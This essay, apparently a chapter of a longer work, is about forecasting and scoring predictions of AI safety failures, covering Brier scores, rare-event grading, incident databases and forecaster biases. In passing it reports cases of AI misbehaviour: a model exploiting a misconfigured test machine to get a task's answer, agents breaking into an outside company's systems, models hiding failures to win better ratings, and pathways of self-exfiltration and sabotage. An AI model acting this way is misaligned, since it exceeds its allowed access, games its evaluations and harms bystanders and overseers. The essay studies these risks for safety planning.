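A year after the release, the hypothetical developer will know whether its contractor's tests damaged anyone's server. How much it can learn from this depends on what it wrote down beforehand. A note that "the agent may reach the internet during a test" would not help, because no outcome could contradict it.

### Writing a forecast that could turn out wrong

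The team needs to give each forecast a deadline, a test of whether the event happened, and a probability. For scenario A, it could write the following, with an illustrative probability: "Within 12 months of the release, an agent in a test run by us or our contractor will run a command on a computer owned by somebody outside both companies. We will decide this from the network logs. We put the probability at 30%." The test should be clear enough that two people reading the logs independently would reach the same answer.

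The team has to record the probability because people misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1975). When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

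The test of whether the event happened is harder to get right. At a 2023 workshop held by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the median forecast was an 80% chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030. "Moderate" meant that the disaster led a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to state concern publicly. Anyone can check whether an official made a statement, but officials comment on many things, and people could still argue about whether an incident was a disaster.

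*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, excluding any that users had prompted. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the forecasters call this a potential counterexample and say it's unclear how much it should count.

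A question can also become unanswerable after people have made their forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so nobody could grade the forecast. The invented developer should decide in advance how to handle its question if, say, it changes contractors.

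### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If scenario A occurs, the team's illustrative 30% forecast scores $0.7^2 = 0.49$, while a colleague's 5% forecast scores about 0.90. If A doesn't occur, the team scores 0.09 and the colleague 0.0025. One outcome isn't enough to tell who is the better forecaster, so people average the score over many forecasts.

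The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If somebody believes the true probability is $q$, the score they should expect from reporting $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$.

Suppose A is the only one of the six scenarios to happen. The team's illustrative forecasts would then have an average Brier score of about 0.12, where lower is better. Someone who gave every scenario 5% would score 0.15, and someone who gave every scenario 50% would score 0.25. The 50% forecaster gave A the highest probability but scores worst because they also gave 50% to five scenarios that didn't happen. The team's six likelihoods add up to 1.03, so it expects about one of these failures in the first year. If four happened, the team would have good reason to think its estimates were too low.

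### Why rare failures resist grading

This works poorly for scenario E, because the team expects to wait decades to see it. Suppose one engineer thinks the yearly risk is 1% and another thinks it is 5%, and an observer starts out giving them equal credit. Each year without the event favours the lower figure by a factor of $0.99/0.95 \approx 1.042$. For the odds to reach 20 to 1, the number of quiet years $n$ must satisfy

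$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^n = 20, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.99/0.95)} \approx 73.$$

Pooling six similar developers would cut the wait to about 12 years, but only if they have the same risk and their failures are independent. The failures probably aren't independent, because developers copy one another's training methods. Models would also change greatly in that time. A single event would shift the odds towards the higher figure by a factor of five, offsetting the evidence from about 39 years without one.

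The calculation also assumes that people notice the event, and successful sabotage would look like another quiet year.

### Near misses and incident databases

The team can learn faster by forecasting the steps of a pathway as well as its end. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction, but says it would have been better if the prediction had been more precise and had come with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

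For scenario A, suppose the team expected to find an open connection in 2% of tests, but 5 of the first 50 have one (illustrative figures). If 2% were right, the chance of finding five or more would be about 0.3%. The team would know within months that its estimate was probably too low, even if no agent had strayed outside its exercise. It would learn much less from these near misses about the later steps, such as whether an agent with a connection would attack a real server. Forecasting each step helps less with scenario E, because staff still have nothing to count for its first step.

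Incident databases let a developer learn from other companies' experience. The public AI Incident Database draws largely on news reports, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's bizarre remark than an open connection that hurt nobody. Its counts also depend on how hard people look for failures. If there were 40 failures every year and the share that became public rose from 10% to 30%, its annual count would rise from 4 to 12. Greater scrutiny may have had a similar effect in summer 2026, since Anthropic checked its own test logs only after events at OpenAI prompted it to.

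NASA collects confidential reports of aviation near misses from pilots and others, and removes their names, which gives them less reason to stay quiet. But NASA warns that the number of voluntary reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs. A developer can calculate a rate for its own tests because it knows how many it inspected. For example, it can calculate a rate if it finds five open connections in 50 inspected tests, but not if it only has five emails reporting open connections.

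### How forecasts of AI progress have done

The best-known successful AI scenario is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls the scenario's predictions "frighteningly accurate". A more careful check, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly rows add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

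This is impressive for a single detailed story, but Kokotajlo didn't give a probability for each prediction, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The number of correct predictions also depends on how hard they were. For example, the State of AI Report, an annual review, has a record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses in 69 forecasts. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the forecasts were of unlikely events, but poor if the events were almost certain.

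For *AI 2027*, the forecasters graded the speed of progress instead. They compared each measured quantity with its value in the scenario and scored its pace, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They averaged the scores by category and concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the forecasters thought this gave one subject too much weight.

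The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. The length of coding task that AI systems can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in the forecasters' central model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. The second figure seems the fairer grade because it uses the forecast that readers saw.

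A grade can also change because the forecasters revise their estimate of the starting point. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explains that the low grade for AI's help with software research came mostly from a new estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

In July 2026 the group changed its overall figure to "more like 75%". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% in August. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance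 of this much acceleration by November. If METR is right, that forecast's Brier score is above 0.92. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Still, anyone who had slowed the whole story to 65% speed in February would have been poorly prepared by the autumn.

Large panels have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress, including on standard tests of mathematics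 and general knowledge.

According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Those averages imply Brier scores of at least 0.82 and 0.57 on these outcomes. Selecting only events that happened makes any cautious forecaster look bad, but the gap between the groups suggests that a strong general forecasting record doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about AI.

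The 2025 survey was more accurate. Its median forecasts were almost exact for machine-learning research tasks and difficult mathematics, and 7 percentage points too high for SWE-bench Verified. The largest error was on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, where forecasters expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. Underestimating hacking ability is a problem for anyone working on scenarios A and C.

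### The thinner record on safety failures

Nearly all these forecasts concern what AI systems can do, and forecasters have much less of a record on how those systems fail. The survey questions closest to this were whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, and all three levels rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, averaging 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. Even these levels reflect what OpenAI believed its models could do, so a rise doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

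A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argues that people can't grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". That is true of the general claim, but a developer can forecast a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own logs in at least 1% of tests, and check the forecast within a week.

Forecasters have also predicted harms that didn't happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mostly praises the 2021 scenario but lists a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda among the scenario's misses. A forecaster who predicts capabilities well may therefore still be wrong about harms.

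### What earlier lists contained

Anthropic's test break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face can be compared with what people had written before July 2026. The closest match is an observation rather than a forecast. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the practice target failed to start. The model found a misconfiguration in the test machine, used it to start its own copy of the target, and read the answer from that copy. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but noted that "when that goal proved impossible, it gathered more resources". OpenAI reported this 22 months before agents with impossible tasks broke into Hugging Face.

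| Text | Date | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus workshop | 2023 | AI systems "coming up with methods of collaborating amongst themselves" in 2025 and 2026 | Any marked harm before about 2028 |
| OpenAI's o1 system card | September 2024 | A model getting around a broken hacking task through a badly configured test machine | An outside victim |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues on late 2025 | April 2025 | An agent that is "a good hacker" and sometimes hides failures to get better ratings | Serious deception outside "a few rigged demos" |
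| The EU's code of practice | July 2025 | "Colluding" with other AI systems, as a source of risk | A pathway from collusion to a particular harm |
| Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways | February 2026 | Models that copy themselves out of the company or undermine other developers | A pathway that starts with a misconfigured test |

Because hindsight can make a partial match look like a correct prediction, a stricter rule is to count a text as correct only if the first cause, the pathway and the harm all match the event. None of the five texts meets this standard. People had already described most of the elements, but none of these texts combined them into a scenario in which a test leads to an attack on a bystander. A safety team would have come very close to predicting the event if it had turned OpenAI's own 2024 observation into a failure scenario by asking what would happen if the misconfigured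 machine led to somebody else's network.

Checking scenarios also requires counting the events the same people described that didn't happen. The Metaculus workshop produced four incompatible pictures of 2030, so at least three must be wrong. In one of them, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians across five countries, causing a wave of resignations. No such campaign has come to light. Someone searching the document for collaborating agents would find a striking match with real events and might never mention the blackmail. The organisers offered these scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts, so they shouldn't be faulted for the mismatch or given much credit for the match.

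### Whether a vivid story seems more likely

Every detail added to a scenario is another thing that has to happen. For any two events $X$ and $Y$,

$$P(X \text{ and } Y) \le P(X).$$

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the details gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each one is unlikely.

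Detail can make a story feel more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be broken off. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all.

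Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then rated that outcome as more likely. But in an experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), the effect depended on how easy the event was to imagine. Students who imagined catching an invented disease thought they were more likely to get it if its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A safety team might therefore overestimate the likelihood of the break-in from scenario A and underestimate that of the subtle sabotage from scenario E.

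A detailed list can also make people overlook what it leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the diagram lacked whole branches, people moved far too little of those branches' probability to "all other problems", and so did experienced mechanics.

None of these experiments involved a safety team that had spent weeks on its estimates, so the size of the effect on such a team is unknown. Readers of *AI 2027* do seem to have needed a reminder, because in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance were somewhat later.

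The invented developer can avoid overestimating the story's likelihood by estimating how common the broad failure is before anyone reads the story. It might ask, "Out of 100 developers like us, how many will have an agent damage an outsider's system this year?" Then it asks how many of those cases would start with a contractor's open connection. The second number can't be higher than the first, because it counts only some of the same cases. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when they asked about numbers of people out of 100 instead of percentages.

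### When to revise the ranking

How far an estimate should move depends on how uncertain it was to begin with. Suppose the team thinks A's true yearly likelihood is either 10% or 50%, with equal chances, which averages 30%. It thinks E's is either 0.05% or 10%, with about a 9.5% chance of the higher figure, which averages about 1%. Updating these beliefs with Bayes' rule gives the following results.

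| Illustrative likelihood | Now | After a year without the failure | After a year with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30% | 24% | 43% |
| **E** | 1% | 0.9% | 9.5% |

If A happened and the loss estimate stayed the same, its expected loss would rise from $1.5 million to about $2.2 million, which would keep it in the lower group. One confirmed case of E would raise its expected loss from $8 million to about $76 million, far above any other scenario on the list. A year without incidents should do little to reassure the team about E.

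People often revise too late and then too much. After METR's November report, many forecasters brought forward their dates for very powerful AI. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that much of this corrected an earlier failure to respond to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months, and worries that some people then overreacted. A developer can reduce both errors by agreeing on a few rules before the next surprise:

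1. Reopen an estimate when the failure happens at any developer, when a measured step falls outside its recorded range, or when a new model, safeguard or contractor changes an assumption. Check the whole list every three months in any case.
2. Write down now what evidence would change each entry. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another well-known AI forecast, does this for every verdict.
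3. Count each piece of evidence once. Ten articles about one attack are one attack, and the team had already allowed for other developers' break-ins when it gave A 30%.
4. Change the estimate as soon as the evidence justifies it, but change the order only if one scenario comes out ahead in at least 75% of simulated draws, the threshold the team chose for the original ranking.
5. Add a near miss that took an unlisted pathway as a new scenario, even if it resembles an old one.
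6. Keep the old number, its date and the reason for the change, and score the forecast that was on record when the event happened.
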